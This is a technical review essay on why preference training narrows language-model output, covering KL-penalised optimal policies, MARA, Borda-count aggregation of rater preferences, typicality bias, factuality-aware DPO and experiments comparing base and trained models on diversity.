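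Giving all good answers the same reward removes the last term but does not make those answers equally likely. At any β, the ratio between the probabilities of two good answers stays the same as in the reference model, which is the model that training started from. Suppose the reference model compares time to a river forty times as often as to a lodger. If both metaphors get the same reward, the river stays forty times as likely. A reward model that scored all good metaphors equally would therefore preserve the reference model's clichés.

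When two answers differ in both score and starting probability, β determines which one the trained model favours. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate a case with two good answers, one scoring 0.75 and the other scoring 1.0 but about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. The trained model gives them equal probability only at β ≈ 0.13. Lowering β past that value switches the favourite from the first answer to the second.

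### Whether forward KL helps

The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages over the policy's own answers. Forward KL, written KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers, so it penalises the policy for neglecting anything that the reference model would write. Many researchers have expected it to preserve variety for that reason. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy under this penalty as well:

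π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they again keep their original ratio. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by showing that training with forward KL has the same best policy as training with reverse KL on transformed rewards, and the transformation keeps equal rewards equal.

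When rewards are unequal, forward KL still concentrates probability on the higher-reward response, but less than reverse KL does. In the worked example at β = 0.1, forward KL would split the two stories 81 to 19 instead of 88 to 12. At β = 0.01 the split would be 98 to 2. On the factual question, the model would be right only 96% of the time at β = 0.1, against 99.997% with reverse KL. Changing the penalty for every prompt would therefore make stories slightly more varied but factual answers considerably less accurate.

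An experiment in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) fits this pattern. Reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics. The paper suggests that forward KL kept the model's output too random for such problems.

### Changing the rewards instead

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the scores. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold above which an answer counts as good. From the good answers in a batch, the algorithm picks the one that the reference model finds most likely and calls it the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives this reward in place of its own:

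r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

A good answer gets a larger bonus the less likely it was to begin with. At β = 0.1, the lodger story would get 0.37 points more than the river story, enough to cancel the river story's forty-to-one lead. Under the best policy, all good answers end up equally likely, while answers below the threshold keep their ordinary scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the two good stories in the worked example would be equally likely and the bad one would remain very rare.

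The same rule also works for a factual question. If only "Mexico" passes the threshold, it is its own anchor, gets no bonus and keeps nearly all the probability. But if the reward model scores a plausible falsehood above the threshold, MARA would raise the probability of a false answer to which the reference model rightly gave a low probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested the method by asking a model, Qwen2.5-3B, for a random integer, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned full reward. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs across a range of β values collapsed to a single answer, usually 1. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and followed the required format just as well.

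A test on creative questions gave more mixed results. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests, using a reward model for scores. They compared MARA with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, on a separate set of prompts:

| Training | Score from a second reward model | Distinct answers | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
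| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA raised quality and the number of functionally distinct answers, but the standard errors on that number are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version stands out. It did not improve the measure based on meaning, where every trained model scored below the starting model. One possible reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of strings of text. Ten wordings of the river metaphor count as ten good answers, and evening out their probabilities does not make the lodger more likely to appear.

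### How training can add to the imbalance

The formula for π* describes where training should end. In the test with 1 and 2, equal rewards should have left the two numbers in their original ratio, so the collapse to one number went further than the formula predicts, unless the starting model hardly ever wrote 2. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mechanism that could account for it. Algorithms learn from the answers they sample, so a common answer gets more updates than a rare one of equal quality. For two answers i and j, they prove that the log-ratio changes at this rate:

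d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

The advantage a is an answer's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Suppose a model gives the river metaphor 60% of the time, the lodger 30% and nonsense 10%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so both metaphors have an advantage of 0.1. The river's update is 0.06 and the lodger's is 0.03. The river's lead therefore grows, although nobody prefers it to the lodger.

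Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, but the equation shows only a drift that stops when the answers in a sample all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. In the example, the two-to-one lead would grow to about four to one by the time nonsense had fallen to 1% of answers, and ten to one at 0.1%. The proof also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the two metaphors back towards their original ratio. The drift therefore matters most when β is very small or zero.

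Their correction divides each answer's reward by its share of the sampled group. If twelve of sixteen good answers use the river and four use the lodger, each river answer gets a reward of 1.33 and each lodger answer gets 4. In the idealised case without a KL penalty, each answer's probability becomes proportional to its original reward. The right factual answer would then have a probability of 100%, and the two stories would have 56% and 44%, again without separate settings.

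The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma-3 on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured the share of valid solutions it found. The correction raised that share from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 9.5% to 61% for logical expressions.

This method is harder to apply to open-ended writing, because someone has to decide when two metaphors count as the same answer. Preference scores cause another problem, because only the differences between them matter. Adding ten points to every score would preserve those differences, but it would make probabilities proportional to the scores almost equal, so a bad answer would be nearly as likely as a good one. The method needs rewards with a real zero, such as those from a checker that marks answers as valid or invalid.

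If a developer knows how often each answer should appear, training can aim for those frequencies directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) rewards a model for correctness and for matching a stated distribution, and measures the match by counting the model's answers. The target for a make-believe die would give each number a probability of one-sixth, while the target for the question about Mexico would give one answer all the probability.

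### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues link the concentration to the raters' votes behind the scores. If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, and the reward model captures this exactly, the best policy gives that answer a probability proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so an 80–20 vote between two answers that are equally likely under π_ref becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. The stories in the worked example correspond to a 55–45 vote, and the best policy keeps that split at β = 1 but shifts it to 88–12 at β = 0.1.

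They trace this to the KL penalty, which does two jobs with one number. It keeps the policy near text that the reference model finds likely, and it keeps the policy's own distribution spread out. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own coefficient:

maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is entropy, which measures how spread out the policy is. H(π, π_ref) is cross-entropy, which is high when the policy's outputs are unlikely under the reference model. Setting α equal to β recovers the ordinary penalty. Raising α alone spreads probability across whole answers without changing which answer is most likely. Sampling temperature, by contrast, flattens the odds one token at a time, which is how the word "felded" ended up in a story.

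The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts, using three measures of diversity and three of quality. For all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure, their method offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. It also improved calibration on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU. DPO had made the model more overconfident than before preference training. A higher α reversed this while keeping accuracy about the same, or slightly higher at modest settings.

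This is the best evidence here against a simple trade-off between facts and variety, since one change improved both diversity and calibration. But the calibration tests measured the probabilities of the letters A to D, not whether the model would say "I don't know". Ordinary DPO was still best on easy and medium mathematics problems, where it helps to concentrate on the most likely solution. The new method did better on hard problems when the model had many attempts.

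A single α also still applies to every prompt. In the worked example, setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 returns the stories to 55% and 45%, but lowers the probability of the right answer to the factual question to 74%. An operator could recover that answer by always choosing the most likely one, but would have to know that the question was factual.

### Where a real conflict can remain

The same vote can call for different treatment depending on the request. Suppose that on a factual question, 80% of raters choose Mexico and 20% choose Argentina by mistake. Users want the model to turn that vote into near-certainty. If 80% prefer the river as a metaphor and 20% prefer the lodger, the minority has expressed a different taste, and the model should still use the lodger some of the time. Both votes produce a gap of about 1.4 points, which has the same effect on both prompts at a given β. A reward function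 could compress the gap for metaphors, but the votes alone provide no training signal for doing so. Hidden context, meaning unrecorded differences in what raters had in mind, makes the scores even harder to interpret.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can set each prompt's distribution independently, which a network with shared weights cannot quite do. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) gives evidence of a tradeoff in one kind of training. It reports that when models are trained to make creative associations, greater diversity can reduce precision, and it advises against using its models for medical advice or legal reasoning.

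When a prompt doesn't show whether the user wants fact or fiction, even a model with unlimited weights and a perfect reward function can't tell which to give. A student who wants the documented history of coffee and a parent who wants the legend may ask for the story in the same words, and the model has only one distribution of responses for each prompt. If it gives the history 70% of the time, 30% of the students get the legend and 70% of the parents get the history. For such prompts, Mohsin and colleagues are right that a single setting has to serve both uses, unless the user or the operator adds something to the prompt.

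## What is lost when both uses are rated on one scale

When a request could be factual or creative, raters, like the assistant, have to assume a purpose before choosing an answer, and the data usually record only the choice. An early suggestion that this narrows what models write appeared in the comments on *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture about the repetitive output of OpenAI's model text-davinci-002.

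The commenter suspected reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference training that uses a reward model. In RLHF, the commenter wrote, people rate outputs on one scale of goodness, whereas they ordinarily judge things as good examples of their kind. A base model behaves as if it first picks a conversational goal and then writes to pursue it. Training on a single rating shifts probability towards the few goals that score well, so the model produces less gibberish but also drops many ordinary human purposes. The commenter proposed collecting ratings under several instructions (is this interesting, helpful, accurate?) and training the model to imitate the resulting spread of answers.

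Another participant accepted this picture of the base model but did not want an assistant to draw its goal at random. They thought it would be better to choose the goal deliberately or to optimise some aggregate of several goals, and that a fixed reward function could do either. That seems right for most requests. Someone who asks which Spanish-speaking country is largest does not want the assistant to choose at random between informing and amusing them.

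A further reply described a case that neither view explains. When people asked trained models for a random number, the models chose some numbers, such as 97, more often than others. It is hard to think of a conversational goal that would make 97 the best choice. The simpler explanation favoured in the reply is that training moves probability onto whatever was already most likely under the base model.

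Conjecture later corrected the post, because text-davinci-002 had probably not been trained with RLHF. According to another comment, OpenAI had trained it to imitate highly rated samples. If so, collapse can come from imitation as well as from reinforcement learning. The complaint about single ratings still applies, since people picked the samples by rating them.

### How one score combines different purposes

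*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when preference data has hidden context, such as a rater's unrecorded identity or purpose, a reward model trained by standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each candidate by its average share of the vote in head-to-head contests. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

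The proof rests on what happens when training has finished. Write p(A, c) for the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer c. At the minimum of the training loss, each answer's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

Σ_c σ(r(A) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(A, c)

The sum runs over all answers to the prompt, and an answer counts as beating itself half the time. The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with more wins on the right must have a higher score. Those wins are the Borda count, up to a constant factor.

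Suppose raters compare three replies to "Tell me the story of how coffee was discovered". Reply A gives the known history, B tells the goatherd legend and labels it a legend, and C is an invented bedtime story. Some 60% of the raters want facts and rank the replies A, B, C, while the other 40% want invention and rank them C, B, A.

| Reply | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Average |
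|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: history | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B: labelled legend | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C: invented tale | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |

A scores highest, so the people who wanted invention get the reply they like least. Reinforcement learning makes this worse. The fitted scores are only about 0.27, 0 and −0.27, but if all three replies are equally likely under the reference model and β is 0.05, the best policy gives A 99.6% of the time. Although the split between purposes was 60–40, the policy almost never gives even the compromise reply.

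If the data record each rater's purpose and the reward model receives it as an input, the conflict disappears. Raters who want facts prefer A to every alternative and those who want invention prefer C, so each group gets its first choice.

The majority's favourite does not always win either. Suppose three-quarters of the 40% who prefer B to A rank the replies B, C, A. B now beats C by 90 to 10 and averages 0.65, against 0.6 for A, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these same proportions in one of their proofs. If the developer had never collected reply C, A would have won by 60 to 40, so the result depends on which other replies are in the pool. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences, because the fact-seekers could make A win by claiming to prefer the invented tale (C) to the labelled legend (B).

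Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly but does great harm to the students who need them.

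The same thing can happen with facts. If 60% of raters want fiction, the invented tale wins the vote over the history. But with the earlier harm scores of 9 for an invented fact and 1 for a dull story, the average harm is 3.6 for the tale and only 0.6 for the history. A better algorithm could not fix this using the same votes because, as the researchers prove, no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

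### When the prompt gives the purpose away

How often this matters depends on whether the reward model can infer the purpose from the prompt. While setting up their main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on both halves of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They expected the model to confuse the two standards, but it could apply the right one because most prompts in the harmlessness half were recognisable attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

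To hide the purpose, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into producing something harmful. The model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful reply in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. The model trained on both was also less accurate than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts (68.2% against 72.6%).

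This is somewhat encouraging for a single reward model, because the purposes of "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" and "Write a metaphor about time" are as clear as those of the original HH-RLHF prompts. The Borda problem remains for requests like the one about coffee. It also remains within creative work, where one rater may reward polish and another surprise, and the prompt doesn't indicate which a given rater prefers.

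The paper's remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that raters were applying different standards, so a developer could use it to decide where to start recording the purpose. The researchers also tried judging each reply by the bottom of its range. One version of this method cut the share of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. This caution suits safety and probably facts, but it would work poorly for metaphors, because a line that some readers love and others hate would score badly.

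### The raters' liking for familiar text

Even raters who share a purpose can share a bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar text, even between answers of equal quality, and call this typicality bias. They draw on psychological findings that people like what they have met before and take text that is easy to process to be truer and better. They model the reward as:

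r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, and ε(x) is noise that affects all answers to a prompt equally. The base model's probability for the text is a proxy for how familiar the text is, and α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The more typical answer, meaning the one a base model gave a higher probability, tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. At these values, an answer that is one standard deviation more typical than the other is rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

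Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more predictable answer may also be clearer or better organised, so part of the estimate may reflect a deserved preference. In four other datasets, where the team could not hold correctness fixed, raters preferred the more predictable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of those datasets, so the preference for predictable answers may not be limited to people.

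Putting the biased reward into the formula for the best policy gives:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The river metaphor starts with a forty-to-one lead over an equally good lodger metaphor, and training now raises that ratio to the power 1 + α/β instead of preserving it. This would explain the favourite random numbers, since all numbers are equally good and familiarity decides between them.

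The size of the effect is less certain than the formula makes it appear. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a metaphor of 20 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token becomes about 0.03 for the whole metaphor. At β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.57, and a ratio of forty to one becomes about 330 to one. Using 0.57 directly would give roughly 10²⁰ to one. Even the smaller ratio assumes that ratings of general helpfulness carry over to metaphors.

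Collecting more comparisons does not remove the bias, because the bias is part of what they measure. Suppose a familiar metaphor beats an equally good fresh one 59% of the time. With a hundred votes, the estimate of its share might fall anywhere from 49% to 69%, and with ten thousand, between 58% and 60%. The developer would have a more precise measure of the bias, but a reward model that fit the votes perfectly would still reproduce it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, point out that Borda aggregation also persists as preference data grow.

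More data of a different kind can restore variety. When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to survey questions, the variety of the models' answers moved towards the human level as the number of examples grew. Those examples showed how widely people's answers ranged, which a set of preferred and rejected answers does not.

Developers can also correct for a bias that they know how to measure. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that in every setting tested, ordinary DPO absorbed biases that raters shared, including those about length and formatting, and that an adjusted version removed most of them. Length is easy to count, but a bias toward familiar text is harder to correct for because familiar text is sometimes what the user needs, as in a letter of condolence or a contract. Zhang and colleagues leave the trained preferences unchanged and prompt the model for several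 answers with their probabilities.

### How one scale can reward confident falsehoods

Raters' taste for smooth prose can harm factual answers too. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A rater may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the plain and correct "Canberra". The paper cites earlier studies for the claim that raters often do this and does not measure it. Because each comparison has only one winner, a reply's style can outweigh its factual errors.

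Their method, F-DPO, adds one piece of information to each answer, a label of factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the algorithm swaps them, so Canberra becomes the winner. It then trains harder on every pair in which a factual answer beats a hallucinated one. The loss for such a pair is:

−log σ(β · (m − λ))

m is how much the policy has raised the log-ratio between the winner and the loser, compared with the reference model. In ordinary DPO, λ is zero. Chaduvula and colleagues set it to 100, so the pressure to favour the factual answer continues long after it would have weakened in ordinary DPO. When both answers are factual or both are hallucinated, the method works like DPO and keeps the raters' preference.

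The researchers started from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 comparisons judged by people and models. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and a language model wrote extra false versions of correct ones. After balancing, 45,000 pairs remained. The hallucination rates in the table are the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before this training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
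|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO did better than DPO on all seven, though it still left Gemma-2-2B less factual than before training. Because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, some of the improvement may come from models learning to match its judgments. The gain was smaller on TruthfulQA, a separate test of questions that invite common misconceptions, where Qwen2.5-14B chose the one true answer 58.5% of the time after F-DPO, up from 50.0%. Qwen3-8B, whose hallucination rate fell by the most percentage points, became slightly less helpful.

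Chaduvula and colleagues rank truth above every other quality whenever the two answers differ in it. That is right for a question about Australia's capital, but a metaphor such as "time is a lodger who leaves with the furniture" is also literally false. If the labeller marked that line as hallucinated and a flat remark about clocks as factual, the swap would teach the model to prefer the flat remark. The labeller therefore has to know which sentences the assistant is presenting as true, or the developer has to restrict the method to factual requests.

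### How well reward models judge stories

Stories have no equivalent of the factual label, so training depends on how well the reward model has captured readers' taste. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,480 pairs of stories posted on a Reddit forum for writing prompts. In each pair, the story with clearly more upvotes counted as the better one. It also had to be the later of the two, so that it had not had more time to collect votes. The researchers balanced the pairs for length because the longer story won 65% of the time in the raw data.

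Small open models judging without special training agreed with the readers on 56–60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Reward models with only a few billion parameters, trained on 43,827 other pairs from the forum, reached 78%. A small model trained on 395,000 or 1.03 million less carefully filtered pairs levelled off at 70% or below, so here too, more data alone did not remove a bias.

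Fein and colleagues also read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. This is some evidence against a universal preference for the familiar. People who read stories for pleasure may reward surprise more than people who are paid to rate helpfulness. If so, the bias toward the familiar depends partly on whom the developer asks and what they are asked to judge.

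The results are worse for reward models trained for general use. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,133 items in which a model must pick the best of four stories, so guessing gives 25%. Eight existing reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and four of them did worse than guessing. With this many items, chance can't explain a score of 14.9%, so the lowest-scoring model must systematically disfavour the chosen stories. Existing reward models also tended to favour machine-written stories over human ones.

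GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored 66.3%. A specialised reward model that Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories scored 75.0%, and 78.8% on items decided mainly by creativity. These percentages are not comparable with LitBench's, because picking one story out of four is harder than picking one out of two. Unlike LitBench's labels, most of these came from a vote by four language models, and people then checked the result, so a high score partly reflects agreement with other models.

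In both studies, models trained on stories judged stories better than models trained on general preferences. But the specialised models still give each story a single score, and LitBench's score reflects what was popular on one forum. Neither test shows whether a reward model would encourage many different good stories or repetition of the same one.

Asking raters separately about creativity, as the commenter under Conjecture's post proposed, creates a problem when the raters are models. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as judges of short stories at each stage of training. They first tested whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. All the models passed when asked which text was "better", but when asked which was "more creative", both base models passed and every model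 trained further failed. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

The same study offers some reassurance about typicality, because training barely increased the models' preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges, even though it made their own stories more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimate that the increase was at most about five percentage points, for the pairs that differed most. Larger and newer judges may also apply the word "creative" more accurately than these did. A developer who wants a separate creativity score can test with little effort whether a judge provides one, by running the scrambled-story check before training on its answers.

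## Experiments on what training for one use does to the other

A model uses the same weights for factual and creative writing, so only experiments can show whether training it for one makes it worse at the other.

### Whether assistant training narrows creative output

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early and much-cited study. According to Skobelev and colleagues, it found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both for a single text and across different texts, but made no meaningful difference to diversity when the model was following general instructions.

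West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, looked at tasks that reward unpredictability. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with four versions trained from it at each size. One was Meta's own assistant, Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tülu 3, an open training recipe. The first was only fine-tuned on example answers, the second was also trained with DPO, and the third went through the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

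The simplest task was to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10, which each model did 1,500 times. Every trained version favoured 7, as people do, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. The base models also favoured 7, but by a much smaller margin. The trained versions were roughly ten or more times worse than the base models on chi-squared, a standard measure of distance from an even spread. Adjusting the temperature did not fix this, and the larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

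The result was different when the models wrote ten numbers in a row. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu versions used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model (18 to 23 on the same measure, against 29) because they avoided repeats. The trained versions most often produced sequences with no repeated number, which a fair generator would do about once in 650 attempts. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a fair generator does. So a trained model can spread out its answers when it can see the earlier ones, but it can't see them when a hundred users ask separately.

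The games were rock paper scissors and hide-and-seek. The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the best reply, so any predictability lowered the model's score. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 at rock paper scissors and 71.4 at hide-and-seek.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
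|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, example answers only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu with DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model scored best in every column. At hide-and-seek, more than half of Tülu's total drop in performance came from fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference training. At rock paper scissors, DPO caused more of the drop than fine-tuning did. The trained versions also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do.

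These tasks are only stand-ins for creativity, and a model can call a program to get a random number. The poetry contest is closer to the question. West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model for four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared pairs drawn from fifteen poems, five per model. They judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate comparisons, making twelve contests and 720 comparisons in total.

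Base-model poems won all four contests for originality. If every poem had been equally likely to win, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 81. The base model won none of the contests for pleasantness and one of the four for preference, where its poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15. Its poems sound clearly different from Tülu's. One about coffee ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while one of Tülu's calls coffee "Warm and dark, a soothing friend".

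Perhaps the most useful result is that a poem's rank for preference had a correlation of 0.34 with its rank for pleasantness and −0.08 with its rank for originality. Training on general preferences would therefore push these models towards pleasant poems, with almost no reward for originality. That fits the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe, though the sample is small. Each contest also picks a single best poem, so we can learn little from it about a typical poem and nothing about how similar a model's poems are to one another.

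### How alike the answers are, within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* measured that resemblance on a much larger scale. It took 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages and collected 50 answers to each from every model. It then used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2 on this measure. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models, asked for a motto for a self-help page, wrote the same one word for word.

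Those figures need a better comparison than unrelated requests, because two good descriptions of the same phone case will share a topic, vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20–32% of the pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains under this stricter comparison. It is unclear how much of it is specific to machines, because the original study collected no human answers to the same requests.

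Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for single words and counting exact matches. When told to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of people in a published survey of American students gave it as their first answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that the two sources shared, with the top answer making up an average of 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the people's. The comparison isn't exact because the students were listing as many examples as they could, but the gap is large. When given no category ("Pick a word"), the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

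*Artificial Hivemind* and the main part of Parikh's census show that finished assistants give similar answers. Neither compares an assistant with the base model it was trained from, so they don't establish whether preference training causes the similarity.

### Which stage is responsible

The case against blaming RLHF began with Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up to the post on text-davinci-002. It compared that model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. When asked for a random number, text-davinci-002 concentrated on 97, and text-davinci-003 did not. On other prompts, the base model was sometimes the most predictable of the three. Conjecture's explanation was that RLHF normally includes a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning does not.

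After OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that RLHF had damaged the model's calibration, Conjecture's researchers accepted that RLHF can concentrate a model's output. But they still said they knew of no strong argument for why it should do so more than fine-tuning does.

The post measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, which a commenter thought was the wrong measure. A model could have many ways to continue at every step and still end every story at a wedding party. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote only greeting-card verse, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topic and form.

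Later data support the commenter. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage of training. In the version trained to reason before answering, short stories became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. Between the base model and the finished one, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Jain and colleagues report, as a preliminary result, that functional diversity need not fall when token entropy does, so entropy is a poor guide to diversity whether it rises or falls.

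Parikh also asked three models the census questions at each stage of their training. The table shows the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Stage | Olmo 3.1 32B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After DPO | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

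In all three, the largest change came with training on the example answers. Part of that change is just the model learning to answer at all, because Parikh had to sample the base models as raw text. To avoid this problem, Parikh compared the probabilities that each base model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the general favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In the largest model, fine-tuning kept the same ranking but put more probability on the top-ranked answer.

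*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, which West co-wrote, reaches a similar view by experiment. In its experiments, fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it, and prompting alone made base models converge much as assistants do. This softens the contrast in West's earlier paper, since base models behave more freely than assistants but still tend towards many of the same outputs.

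"Serendipity" is an exception, because preference training partly reversed the effect of fine-tuning. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never produced the word in 199 attempts. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model produced it 14% of the time. DPO then reduced that to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

Training data matters at least as much as the method. Karouzos and colleagues compared two lines of Olmo 3 that went through the same three training stages with different data. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models. The Instruct line learned from a broader set of sources. The figures show the change in variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

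| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The Think line alone would suggest that the example answers caused the loss of variety, while the Instruct line alone would suggest that DPO caused much of it. In the Think line, DPO had little variety left to remove. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, and its own example answers raised variety from 38% of the base level to 62%, which shows that fine-tuning can widen a model's output as well as narrow it.

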